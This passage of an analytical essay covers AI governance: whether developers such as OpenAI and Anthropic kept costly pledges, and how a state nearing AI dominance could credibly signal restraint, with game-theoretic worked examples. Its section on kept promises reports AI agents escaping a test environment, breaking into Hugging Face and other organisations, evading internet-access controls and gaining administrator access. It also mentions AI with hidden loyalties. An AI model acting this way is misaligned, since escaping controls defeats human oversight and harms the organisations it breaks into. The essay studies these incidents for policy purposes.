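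Investors can refuse to provide more money, which is a serious threat to a company that spends more than it earns but a weaker one as revenue grows. Founders can also protect themselves with shares that carry extra votes. Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta, so unhappy shareholders can sell their shares but can't dismiss him. Even powerful investors would be poor at enforcing a promise to share profits or delay a product, since they often gain if the company breaks it.

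A company's leaders are therefore fairly tightly constrained for now, mainly by governments and competitors. These constraints would be most fragile if the company's leaders and a country's political leaders worked together. The government would then not want to enforce the law against the company, and the company could give the government the means to ignore everyone else.

### Keeping the power to refuse

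*AI-Enabled Coups* recommends that developers and governments agree on rules against using AI to seize power, check AI systems for hidden loyalties, and give several independent bodies access to the most capable systems. AI systems might themselves refuse unlawful orders if developers built them to. Many of the other safeguards are meant to give people inside and outside government the powers that Myerson's captains and the English Parliament had.

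One option is to divide control. A government could buy its military AI from several suppliers and require more than one institution to approve any change to how a system responds to orders. Those institutions would need their own experts and their own AI. In the fictional 80,000 Hours scenario described earlier, members of the oversight council judged a company using advice that the company itself supplied. Their seats on the council gave them little of the access to power that Meng considers necessary.

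Legislatures could also require the executive to renew its permission to use AI at regular intervals. The US Constitution already forbids Congress to fund the army for more than two years at a time. Congress could set a similar limit on the computing power and AI services that the security forces use, so that permission would lapse unless Congress voted to renew it. This would be the closest modern equivalent of William's six-month customs grants. It would work only if the executive could not pay for the systems another way, and if someone could actually switch them off.

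Courts and legislative committees would need to know what officials had asked AI systems to do. Human subordinates remember unlawful orders and sometimes talk about them. A government that replaced those subordinates with AI could keep secure records of important instructions and let judges, legislators and independent auditors inspect them. Some military work would have to stay secret, as it does now, so a small committee might see records that the public could not. The public would then depend on a few people whom the executive might pressure or mislead.

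Whistleblowers can help when official oversight fails. A 2025 California law protects certain employees of AI developers who report catastrophic risks, but it defines those risks mainly by deaths, injuries and financial damage. An engineer who discovered that a model was secretly loyal to an executive might not be covered. Whistleblowers also need to be able to report to someone who will respond. Myerson's captains learn of one another's complaints and can act on them together, but an engineer whose report is ignored has nobody to act with.

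These measures would have drawbacks. More people with access to powerful AI means more opportunities for theft or misuse, and a government that needs several approvals may react too slowly in an emergency. 80,000 Hours also warns that people in power could remove safeguards once they became inconvenient. It is more hopeful that safeguards can be adopted, because almost everyone would lose from an extreme concentration of power, including most of the people who are powerful today.

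That makes it important to start while the executive still needs other people's consent. Parliament won its bargain with a king who had no independent income and could not lawfully keep a standing army without its approval. A legislature that waited until the security forces ran on AI that only the executive controlled would have much less to bargain with.

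## How AI developers and governments have kept promises that became costly

AI developers and governments have already made promises about AI that later conflicted with their interests. None of them is dominant enough to be beyond punishment, so their record only partly tests the theory. But it does show which promises survived financial, competitive or political pressure, and who was able to insist on them.

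### OpenAI's pledge to help a rival

In its 2018 Charter, a statement of principles, OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before OpenAI did, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project will succeed within two years. OpenAI worried that a race in the last stages would leave too little time for safety.

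When it set up a for-profit arm, OpenAI (2019) said it would merge with another project that shared its values even if its investors then received less, or nothing. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* later described the pledge as one way the company had tried to align its incentives with a good outcome.

OpenAI's pledge requires nothing of it until a rival is close to building AGI, and OpenAI decides whether that rival is close enough and careful enough. A company that has spent hundreds of billions of dollars would have strong reasons to find fault with its competitor. It might also sincerely believe that no rival had met the test, since experts disagree about how near AGI is.

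In its Charter, OpenAI pledged to step aside for a safer project. After the company published new principles in April 2026, *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing* (Desmarais, 2026) reported that it would no longer do so. The new text, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), does leave the pledge out. In it, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote only that the company expected to work sometimes with governments and other AGI projects to solve serious safety problems before going further. But the Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026 with the pledge intact. *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by Not For Private Gain, a group critical of OpenAI's change of structure, explains that the pledge would bind the company legally only if OpenAI wrote it into its certificate of incorporation, which it has not done.

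The pledge also covers only a race that OpenAI is losing. If OpenAI gained great influence over AGI, the relevant promise would be the Charter's broader one to use that influence for the benefit of all and avoid unduly concentrating power. A weak party would need that promise most, but the Charter includes no way to measure whether OpenAI is keeping it.

### The profit cap and the nonprofit

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it promised that its first outside investors would receive at most 100 times what they put in, and that the nonprofit would own everything above investors' limits. It expected to set lower limits for later investors. The cap resembled the Windfall Clause, a proposal for AI companies to pledge a share of extreme profits in advance. The nonprofit would also control the company, and only directors without a financial stake could vote when investors' interests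 might conflict with the mission. OpenAI called itself "legally and personally" committed to the mission, but kept the right to change how it pursued that mission.

OpenAI's cap on investor returns allowed an investor who put in $10 million to receive up to $1 billion, so it would cost that investor nothing unless the company became extraordinarily successful. By October 2025 OpenAI was worth about $500 billion, and reaching the cap was no longer a remote possibility. The cap had also become looser. The Economist reported in 2023 that a rule change would raise it by 20% a year from 2025, which would double it about every four years.

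In May 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced that it would replace its capped-profit structure with ordinary shares. Altman told employees that the cap had made sense when it looked as if one developer might dominate, but not in a world with many great AGI companies. He also said OpenAI needed hundreds of billions of dollars for computing power and might eventually need trillions. If one developer did become dominant, the public would no longer have the promise OpenAI had designed for that case.

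The nonprofit instead received 26% of the company, worth about $130 billion. The old caps are not public, but suppose they would have limited everyone else to $1 trillion in total. If OpenAI paid out $1.2 trillion, the nonprofit would get $200 billion under the caps and $312 billion from its 26% stake. If OpenAI paid out $10 trillion, the nonprofit would get $9 trillion under the caps but only $2.6 trillion from its stake. The nonprofit will also get extra shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years, but OpenAI has not disclosed how many. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that the prospect of extra shares gives the nonprofit a reason to favour speed over caution.

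Nonprofit control survived better, although keeping it was also expensive. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to leave the nonprofit with a minority stake and charitable work in fields such as health and education. Investors had pressed for the change. According to Obsolete's *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control*, investors in the last two funding rounds could reportedly demand back $26.6 billion, plus interest, if OpenAI did not end the nonprofit's control by certain deadlines.

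The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities, were an obstacle to OpenAI's restructuring. Delaware's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). After talks with both offices, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control. In October, the attorneys general agreed, with conditions, not to object to the new structure.

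The memorandum that the California Attorney General (2025) signed with OpenAI gives OpenAI's nonprofit sole power to appoint the company's directors. On questions of safety and security, those directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns. A committee of the nonprofit can halt a model's release even if OpenAI's risk thresholds would allow it. OpenAI must give California at least 21 days' notice before the nonprofit agrees to a change in the company's control or mission. A San Francisco court settles any disputes, and neither side can end the agreement alone.

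These terms have gaps. The nonprofit keeps its control only while it holds a special class of shares, which its own board can give up. When the restructuring closed, all but one of the nonprofit's directors also sat on the company's board. Two-thirds of the shareholders can also remove up to a third of the company's directors in any year. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) quoted the consumer advocate Robert Weissman, who called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business. When the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman in 2023, it might have been attempting to do so, but he soon returned.

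Even so, OpenAI kept more of this promise than it had planned to, because two public officials could have gone to court over a deal it needed. The public had no such representative in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, its largest early investor, so the two companies could rewrite it whenever both wanted to, even if other people were relying on it. The contract originally excluded AGI from Microsoft's commercial rights, which left OpenAI free not to sell AGI if selling it would be bad for humanity. The 2025 restructuring removed that protection. Willison (2026) concluded in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* that what remained of the clause appeared to end in April 2026.

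### Using a company's assurances against it

On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI over an attack that July in which hundreds of the company's AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* brings claims under general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. It alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran such tests under strict control and constant oversight, but did not follow its internal policies.

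If a court agrees, its ruling could make voluntary safety promises partly enforceable. A company might have no duty to promise constant monitoring, but if it made that promise, it could be liable for misleading people who believed it. The ruling would not help against a company that openly withdrew its promise before breaking it, and it might lead cautious lawyers to advise companies to promise less.

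The case also shows how much outsiders may not know. California says OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) notes that this is more than the company had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found. The state accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas mostly with published material and heavily edited messages. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI developer has identified, and that it has engaged constructively with the state. The court has not yet ruled on the allegations.

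### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic, a rival developer founded by former OpenAI employees, adopted its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The company promised to pause the training or release of more powerful models if it lacked the safeguards the policy required for them. Anthropic's board could change the policy, and outsiders had no clear way to enforce it. In May 2025 the company applied stricter protections to its Claude Opus 4 model because it could not rule out that the model would help people make dangerous weapons. Applying them took effort, but Anthropic did not have to pause training or release.

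Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argued that if one careful developer stopped while others carried on, the less careful ones would set the pace. It also thought a company could hardly achieve the strictest safeguards alone. It promised instead to publish safety plans and regular reports on the risks from its models.

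The argument has some force, since a pause that only changes which company is ahead might not make anyone safer. But Anthropic already had competitors in 2023, and a 2024 version of the policy let it relax its safeguards if a rival reached the same level of danger without them. A promise to stop is most useful in a close race, but the new policy no longer requires Anthropic to stop in one. The requirement might apply to a developer far in the lead, which would lose little by stopping, but by then few outsiders could make it stop.

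### Voluntary agreements between companies and governments

In July 2023 seven AI companies made voluntary commitments to the White House, and nine more joined later. These included testing models before release and protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), by Jennifer Wang and colleagues, scored all 16 companies on what they had made public. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was 52%. The average for protecting model weights was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

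A company with a low score may still have kept its promise. It might guard its models well but publish nothing about how, perhaps for good security reasons. But outsiders then can't distinguish it from a company that did nothing.

The White House tried voluntary commitments again on 29 September 2026. According to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*, leaders of OpenAI, SpaceX, Meta, Anthropic, Nvidia and Google signed an accord promising "robust internal controls". The Associated Press reported that it also provides for an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. An auditor could fill some of the gaps that Wang and colleagues found, if it were independent and published its results. But the accord is not legally binding. State officials have so far been the most willing to hold a developer to its promises, and President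 Trump signed an order in 2025 aimed at blocking state laws on AI safety.

The United States and China made an even looser arrangement that month. Axios reported on 25 September that they had agreed to set up a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for discussing AI incidents, with the next exchange due by November. Regular talks could help each side learn what the other is doing, but neither government had to give anything up to start them.

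### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Governments can also put pressure on a developer that wants to keep its promises. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the US Department of Defense in July 2025, but would not let the military use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The department wanted Claude to be available for "all lawful uses". After talks failed, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced he would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that also restricts defence contractors from using its products in their work for the department. OpenAI signed its own agreement with the department on 28 February 2026, and Hegseth made the designation formal on 3 March.

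Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two different laws. In August a federal judge in San Francisco ruled for the company. The judge found that one designation was unlawful and unconstitutionally punished Anthropic for speaking out, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one.

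The appeals court asked only whether the Department of War's decision was reasonable, and deferred to the department because national security was involved. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the judges accepted evidence that Claude had refused some questions at one agency and that Anthropic had objected to a potential operation. The department feared that a model might refuse to cooperate during a military operation, causing deaths. The majority did not require proof that Anthropic meant harm, though the dissenting judge would have.

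The court also relied on the fact that Anthropic trains the model and could in theory change it through updates. A developer needs some continuing control over its AI to limit how a government uses it, and here that control became a reason to exclude the developer. In October, seventeen former national security officials asked the court to reconsider. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* quotes their warning that no company can keep a commitment to safety if "any safeguard DOD dislikes" can lead to a designation. The government can reasonably reply that an army cannot let a supplier decide during a war which lawful orders its equipment will follow. But it could have met that concern by buying from someone else, without restricting what its contractors used.

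Anthropic kept both limits and could afford to do so. Desmarais puts its valuation in April 2026 at $800 billion, 4,000 times the value of the contract. But the designation also put its business with defence contractors at risk. The dispute was still going on in late November. Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, reported on 18 November that the government had asked the full appeals court not to rehear the case.

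### Pauses that nobody could demand

Developers have sometimes paused training or shelved a release when they had no obligation to anyone in particular to do so. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI stopped part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, and it reported in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it had delayed its largest planned run of that kind until 28 August. It announced a wider pause in September, after an agent in training had got around controls on its internet access. The Wall Street Journal then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of its new model GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

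Anthropic found that its models had broken into outside organisations during badly configured tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it announced that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

Pausing can lose a developer its lead when competitors are only months behind, so these pauses are evidence that developers will sometimes slow down without being forced to. They are weaker evidence that a developer would keep a promise to an outsider, because both companies had their own reasons to stop. California alleges that OpenAI's agents had gained administrator-level access to some of the company's critical systems, which any company would want to prevent. OpenAI also had to satisfy investigators.

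In September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Such evaluators might have learned of the 80 losses of control long before a state issued subpoenas. But a company that admits evaluators voluntarily can also ask them to leave, and these promises will only really be tested when evaluators find something that would delay an important product.

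### The cases compared

| Commitment | Who could enforce it | What made it costly | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: stop competing with a safer project close to AGI and assist it (2018) | Mainly OpenAI itself | Giving up the race and investors' returns | Untested. Still in the Charter in June 2026 |
| OpenAI: cap on investors' returns (2019) | The nonprofit and state attorneys general | The need for far more capital | OpenAI dropped it openly in 2025 |
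| OpenAI: nonprofit control (2019) | State attorneys general | Investors could reportedly reclaim $26.6 billion | OpenAI kept it in a weaker form |
| OpenAI and Microsoft: no commercial rights to AGI for Microsoft (2019) | The two companies | The commercial value of AGI | The exclusion ended in 2025, and the rest of the clause apparently in 2026 |
| Anthropic: pause if safeguards are not ready (2023) | Anthropic's board | Competitors would carry on | Anthropic removed it openly in 2026 |
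| Sixteen companies: White House commitments (2023) | No one directly | Security, testing and disclosure | Average score of 52% on public evidence |
| Anthropic: two limits on military use | Anthropic, through its contract and control of the model | A lost contract and exclusion from defence work | Anthropic kept them, and the lawsuits continue |
| OpenAI and Anthropic: pauses in training and testing (2026) | No one directly | Delay in a close race | Both companies carried them out |
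| OpenAI and Anthropic: embedded evaluators (2026) | No one directly | Outsiders would see failures early | Too recent to judge |
| Six companies: White House accord (2026) | No one | Controls and outside audits | Too recent to judge |

An outside enforcer seems to help, but not every case fits that pattern. The attorneys general preserved part of the OpenAI nonprofit's control but let the profit cap go, so an enforcer protects only what it decides to insist on. Anthropic kept its limits on military use although no outsider could have forced it to. There are so few cases that one more court ruling or one secret breach could change this conclusion. The cases also include only promises that attracted attention, usually because someone was fighting over them, and omit any that companies kept or broke quietly.

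Competition played a large part in the clearest retreats. Anthropic did not want to stop while its rivals continued, and OpenAI wanted to raise money on the same terms as other companies. A dominant developer would not have these reasons to break its word, so it might find some promises easier to keep. But it would have less to fear from the investors, customers and officials who restrain developers now. The Department of Defense came closest of these actors to being a strong party because it could shut Anthropic out of a whole market, but it still had to defend that decision before judges and lost once.

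OpenAI and Anthropic also changed their most important promises in public. An open change may eventually harm people who relied on a promise as much as a secret breach would, but it gives them time to respond. In December 2024, OpenAI announced its plan to end nonprofit control, and the attorneys general had ten months to negotiate before the new structure took effect.

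## Signals that a leading state would hold back

A state about to gain a decisive strategic advantage has good reason to convince its rivals that it will leave them alone, because if they expect the worst, they may attack while they still can. Patell and Guest, of GovAI and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, examine whether the United States could make such a promise believable to China and other adversaries. Under this strategy, which they call restraint, the United States would commit not to threaten an adversary's survival ("trampling"), even if its AI would let it do so easily.

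This promise is narrow, because a country safe from trampling could still lose every trade dispute, or never receive the share of AI's benefits that the United States had agreed to give it. Restraint assumes that a state may gain a DSA and tries to limit what that state does with it, whereas proposals such as Katzke and Futerman's agreement not to build superintelligence try to stop anyone from gaining one.

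### Why a signal may lose its force

Governments often try to show their intentions with costly signals, which are actions that people believe because they require a sacrifice. A government that mobilises its troops in a crisis spends money that a bluffer might prefer to keep, and it also becomes better prepared to fight. Restraint is harder to signal, because rivals need evidence of how a state will behave after AI has transformed its position.

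One difficulty, the power shift problem, is that losses that would deter a state today may be trivial to it once it is dominant. A fine of $1 trillion would be about 3% of what the American economy now produces in a year. If AI made the economy ten times larger, the same fine would be about 0.3%. Past good behaviour, such as the American record in its alliances after 1945, also loses value as evidence once the state is dominant.

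The type shift problem is that a state's leaders, or their aims, may change before the state has to keep its promise. Models of signalling usually give each state a fixed "type", which here means how much its leaders would want to exploit a DSA. But governments lose elections, and leaders change their minds. Patell and Guest add that no official has ever held power on this scale, so adversaries may assume that it would corrupt whoever held it.

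### Four kinds of cost

Patell and Guest use a classification by the political scientist Kai Quek, who sorts costly signals into four kinds by when the state takes the loss and whether the loss depends on what it does later. A new shop that wants customers to trust it could use all four.

| Kind of signal | When the signaller pays | What the shop could do | What a leading state could do |
|---|---|---|---|
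| Tying hands | Later, and only if it breaks its promise | Offer a money-back guarantee | Make a public promise that voters and allies would punish it for breaking |
| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | Buy expensive fittings | Fund a large research project on making AI obey restrictions |
| Instalment cost | Later, whatever it does | Sign a ten-year lease | Commit itself to funding that research every year |
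| Reducible cost | Now, but it recovers the money if it keeps its promise | Leave a deposit with a trade association | Place assets with a third party, which keeps them if the state attacks |

The shop's fittings and lease can reassure customers because a swindler who planned to disappear within a month would not want to pay for them. Signals of this kind are less obviously reassuring when they come from a state that expects to dominate the world.

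### The game, move by move

Patell and Guest test the signals in a game between a leader, which is approaching a DSA, and a rival. The leader's government is either restrained, in which case it gains nothing by exploiting the advantage, or aggressive, in which case it gains V_D. Only the leader knows which it is. The game has three moves:

1. The leader chooses a signal of size m.
2. The rival sees the signal and decides whether to start a preventive conflict, which costs each side c and ends the game.
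3. If the rival waits, the leader gains the DSA and decides whether to exploit it, which would cost the rival V_B.

If neither side attacks, both score zero, minus anything the leader gave up to send its signal. Suppose that V_D is 100, c is 20 and V_B is 200. Without a signal, the rival attacks if it thinks the leader is more than 10% likely to be aggressive, because a 10% chance of losing 200 is as bad as a certain loss of 20.

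Now suppose the leader ties its hands with a promise that carries a penalty of 60 if broken. An aggressive leader would still gain 40 by breaking it, so it would make the promise, wait for the advantage and then attack. The promise works only if the penalty, m, is at least as large as the gain from attacking, V_D, which is 100 here. Both kinds of leader then make the promise and keep it, so the rival can rely on it even though it still can't tell which kind it faces.

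Voters and other countries seem unlikely to impose a penalty as large as 100 on a dominant state. Patell and Guest think some penalty would remain, since even a dominant country might prefer leading willing partners to ruling as a tyrant, but they doubt this would be enough by itself.

Sunk costs are a worse signal of restraint. An aggressive leader that accepts a sunk cost of m and avoids the war ends up with 100 − m, compared with −20 if it refuses and the rival attacks, so it will accept any cost up to 120. A restrained leader does not stand to gain from conquest, so it will accept at most 20, the amount it saves by avoiding the war. An aggressive leader would therefore accept any sunk cost that a restrained one would, and would gain more by doing so. Instalment costs fail for the same reason.

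This result depends on both kinds of leader disliking war equally. If a restrained leader counted preventive war as a loss of 150 and an aggressive one still counted it as a loss of 20, the restrained leader would accept a sunk cost of 130 and the aggressive one would not. A leader that is reluctant to use force may well also dislike war more. But for the signal to work, the difference would have to be larger than everything the aggressive leader hoped to gain from dominance, and the rival would have to know this.

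A reducible cost deters an attack at the same level as a tied-hands penalty. A leader that deposits 100, and forfeits it by attacking, gains nothing overall from an attack worth 100. Unlike a public promise, the deposit doesn't depend on voters or allies being angry enough to impose the penalty, but someone has to keep it safe from a state with a decisive strategic advantage (DSA).

In another version of the game, an aggressive leader also fears leaving its advantage unused, because the rival might then build powerful AI of its own. If the leader would lose at least 20 by leaving the advantage unused and at least 120 by breaking the promise, it does no better by promising than by facing war at once. Only restrained leaders can then be expected to make the promise, so the rival can treat it as a sign of restraint. But the rival would identify an aggressive leader only by its refusal to promise,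 and the two would then go to war.

### What happens if the leadership changes

Patell and Guest then allow for a chance p that a restrained government turns aggressive before it gains the DSA. If the rival waits, it expects to lose p × 200. It would lose 20 by going to war, so it prefers to wait only if p is at most 10%. Suppose each American election had a 5% chance of permanently bringing in an aggressive government. The total risk would be just under 10% after two elections and about 14% after three, so a promise that had to survive three elections would not prevent the war.

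The calculation assumes that a government that turns aggressive will exploit its advantage. But a penalty of 100 also restrains an aggressive government, which is why the promise worked in the earlier game. A change of leadership matters only if the new leaders would gain more from breaking the promise than they would lose from the penalty. Leaders who valued dominance at 150 would break the promise for a net gain of 50.

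The power shift problem can produce the same result without a change of leaders. If economic growth reduced the real weight of the penalty from 100 to 30, a leader who had always valued dominance at 100 would now break the promise. A designer worried about either problem would want a penalty that was much larger than needed to deter today's leaders and that grew with the economy.

The 10% limit also depends on preventive war doing the rival relatively little harm and being certain to stop the leader's AI programme. If the rival would lose 100 in the war, as it might if both states had nuclear weapons, it would tolerate a 50% chance of exploitation. If it would lose 20 but had only an even chance of stopping the programme, the limit would be 20%. A nuclear rival that doubted it could stop the programme might therefore need much less reassurance than in the basic game.

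### What the United States could do now

Patell and Guest propose several measures that would not need new technology. They think each would probably be inadequate alone but several together might be enough.

Diplomacy is the easiest of these signals to start. Regular talks give rivals some evidence of what American officials care about, and officials can use them to emphasise projects that would benefit everyone, such as eradicating diseases. Talks also help with the type shift problem, because each new government can renew the promise, and rivals will notice if it does not. But private assurances are easy to give, so an aggressive government would give them too. The United States also might not learn that its rivals had never believed it until they attacked.

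The president could appoint people whose careers show respect for other countries' sovereignty, especially to posts that oversee secret weapons. But foreign governments may find such records hard to judge, and appointees might behave differently with a decisive strategic advantage available. The president can also dismiss most senior officials, so a rival would learn more from a government that kept such people in office when they disagreed with it.

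The government could also require its agencies' AI systems to follow a model specification (a document that sets out how a developer wants its AI to behave) that protects other countries' sovereignty. It could publish the procedure for changing the specification, audit any removal of the restrictions, and limit who may use an unrestricted model. Funding research on making AI follow its specification would be a weaker signal, because a government with no interest in restraint would also want obedient AI.

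Weapons designed with powerful AI would probably fall under Special Access Programs, the Pentagon's rules for protecting its most sensitive military secrets. The defence secretary can "waive" normal reporting for some of these programmes, so that only a few senior members and staff of the relevant congressional committees know about them. Patell and Guest suggest ending this option for weapons derived from AI, and declaring that the United States would use such weapons only in response to aggression. But they recognise that new rules for AI superweapons could convince adversaries that the weapons were coming.

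Their most detailed proposals concern war powers. The US Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, but presidents have often used force without asking it first. Under the War Powers Resolution, a president who does this must report to Congress within 48 hours and normally stop within 60 days. In 2011 the Obama administration argued that its air campaign in Libya did not amount to "hostilities", so the 60-day limit did not apply. That campaign, which helped to overthrow Qaddafi after he had disarmed, also showed how easily a president could get around Congress.

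Congress could require the president to consult it before any use of force against a foreign state. Members introduced bills to reform war powers in 2014, 2021 and 2023, but none became law. A new bill would also need to be worded to cover attacks by AI systems, which could be over in an hour and involve no soldiers. The 2014 bill covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week.

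Covert action leaves even more room for evasion. The president must normally tell the congressional intelligence committees about an operation before it begins, but in "extraordinary circumstances" may tell only eight senior members of Congress. If the president gives no advance notice, the law requires a report in a "timely fashion", but Congress and the White House have disagreed about what that means. Patell and Guest want Congress to set a deadline and to require notice to more of its committees when a covert operation could amount to the use of force.

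Most of these measures share the weakness of relying on Americans to object on behalf of a foreign adversary. Chinese officials would not see what a congressional committee saw, and they might doubt that Congress would give up a chance of lasting dominance to protect China. A declaration about AI weapons would also let the United States decide what counted as aggression. The American government partly justified its 2025 strikes on Iran's nuclear programme as defending another country, and Patell and Guest note that it could justify trampling in the same way.

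The measures would be more useful against a president who wanted to act alone. Consultation takes time, brings in more people who might object or leak the plan, and makes a secret attack harder. But the penalties might not add up as they do in the game. If ten separate rules each added 10 to the penalty for an attack, a president prepared to break one might see little reason to respect the other nine.

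### How much reassurance is enough

Patell and Guest accept that these steps would not fully reassure a rival that was certain the United States would gain a DSA and use it. Their case for restraint rests largely on rivals' uncertainty. Rivals may doubt that a DSA is possible, that the United States will get one, or that it would want to use it against them. They may also expect any advantage to be temporary, in which case a promise would need to last only until they caught up.

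Using the earlier numbers, suppose that a rival sees a 40% chance that a DSA is possible, a 50% chance that the United States would get it if so, and a 60% chance that it would then use it for trampling. The combined risk is 12%, just above the 10% at which the rival attacks. If restraint measures reduce the chance of trampling to 45%, the combined risk falls to 9% and the rival waits, even though it still thinks the United States quite likely to abuse a DSA.

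By the same arithmetic, a signal could backfire. If announcing new rules for AI weapons also raised the rival's estimate of the chance that a DSA was possible from 40% to 60%, the combined risk would be 13.5%, higher than before the United States acted. This seems a good reason to begin with measures that make sense even without powerful AI, such as tighter rules on covert action.

Partial reassurance is probably the most useful idea in the paper, but it has limits. Reducing a rival's fears by a quarter prevents a war only if the rival was already close to deciding against one. A government might also plan for the worst case instead of multiplying probabilities. And the uncertainty may disappear at the most dangerous moment, when American systems are visibly pulling ahead and the rival has little time left to act.

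Karl Mueller, writing in the Perry World House collection, gives another reason for modest expectations. A country's reputation changes slowly because foreign observers can nearly always find some action or remark that fits their suspicions. An all-out race for AI may make the United States look more threatening, but holding back would not necessarily make it look much safer. When a country's words and actions conflict, Mueller expects rivals to judge it by its actions.

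He also advises a leading state not to exaggerate its AI's capabilities to a nervous rival. In the example, lowering the rival's estimate of the probability that a DSA is possible from 40% to 30% would reduce the risk to 9% without any promise. Fearon's argument that AI will not end nuclear deterrence could help if Chinese leaders believed it. But the US government has fairly little influence on this discussion, and AI companies have a strong interest in making their technology sound decisive because that attracts investment.

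### Restraint by the rival, and resilience

The threat of attack could itself keep the leader in check. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang describe "mutual assured AI malfunction", in which each great power would sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance, and the prospect of sabotage would deter them all from trying. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja later defended the idea by arguing that "states cannot trust that rivals won't use ASI [artificial superintelligence] against them". Patell and Guest object that this leaves out the possibility of building trust deliberately.

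In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a RAND essay from February 2026, Mazarr rejects the threat of sabotage for more practical reasons. He argues that neither the United States nor China could destroy hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. Neither would know when the other had gone far enough to justify a war, and each would watch the other so anxiously that a mistake could start one. He proposes that the two countries formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes.

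This promise would restrain the rival, while Patell and Guest's would restrain the leader. The two could be exchanged, but they would not be equally durable. While the leader was still vulnerable, the rival would have to decide whether to keep its promise not to attack. The leader would face its own decision later, when the rival could no longer respond. Mazarr accepts that the United States and China trust each other too little for promises to solve the problem, but he sees promises as a basis for further steps, including visible restraint in how the United States uses new AI capabilities.

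The main part of his strategy is resilience, which means dispersing and protecting AI facilities, improving cybersecurity and preserving the ability to retaliate. Frelinger and Mueller's RAND strategy has a similar emphasis. It aims to make the American AI industry harder to disrupt and to counter the military uses that adversaries find for AI, rather than to win the race or slow it. Resilience is attractive partly because it can work even if nobody's promises are believable.

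The rival's resilience would also make a promise of restraint easier to keep. If China could protect itself well enough to cut the American gain from exploitation from 100 to 40, a penalty of 40 would make the promise credible. If it also cut its own possible loss from 200 to 80, it could tolerate a 25% chance of exploitation instead of 10%. American resilience has a more mixed effect, because it makes a preventive attack less likely to succeed but also removes one of the few ways China could punish a broken promise. Mueller points out that a state cannot make itself as safe as possible from attack and also reassure others by staying vulnerable.

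How much reassurance is necessary depends on how suddenly power would shift. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps and at different times in different fields, so that no single moment offers complete dominance. He also reports that, by most accounts, Chinese officials see the competition as gradual, with no moment of profound disadvantage approaching. If he is right, modest reassurance may be enough for now, though he acknowledges that a single sharp threshold could change both governments' views.

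*AI and Grand Strategy* (2026), an essay by Erica Lonergan and Benjamin Jensen for the Washington think tank CSIS, uses "restraint" differently, to mean a foreign policy with fewer military commitments and more attention to the economy at home. In their view, Chinese progress in AI does not threaten American survival, because the United States has nuclear weapons and a secure position. They would invest in chips, energy and data centres and rely less on punitive trade measures against China.

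Such a policy might calm a rival, but it includes no promise about what the United States would do with a DSA. A country could bring its troops home, build the world's best AI and later use it against everyone. The essay is more relevant to reputation. CSIS contrasts its proposals with the overseas raids and threats to seize land in the first year of President Trump's second term. Cebul and colleagues found that a record of restraint makes assurances more believable, so the raids and threats would have made an American promise harder to believe.

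### Whether restraint concedes too much

Some Americans would object to giving up an advantage to comfort an adversary. Patell and Guest reply that the United States would be acting for its own benefit, because a preventive war would be terrible even if it won. They point out that during the Cold War the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces to keep relations with the Soviet Union stable rather than to maximise its chance of winning a nuclear war.

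The reply is convincing for a government that does not want to trample anyone, since that government gives up nothing it values and avoids some risk of war. It is much weaker for an aggressive government, the kind that most needs restraining. In the game, an aggressive leader that makes no promise gains 100 if its rival holds back and loses 20 if the rival attacks. That leader would accept binding restraint only if it thought the chance of war was above 83%, and few analysts think a preventive war over AI is nearly that likely.

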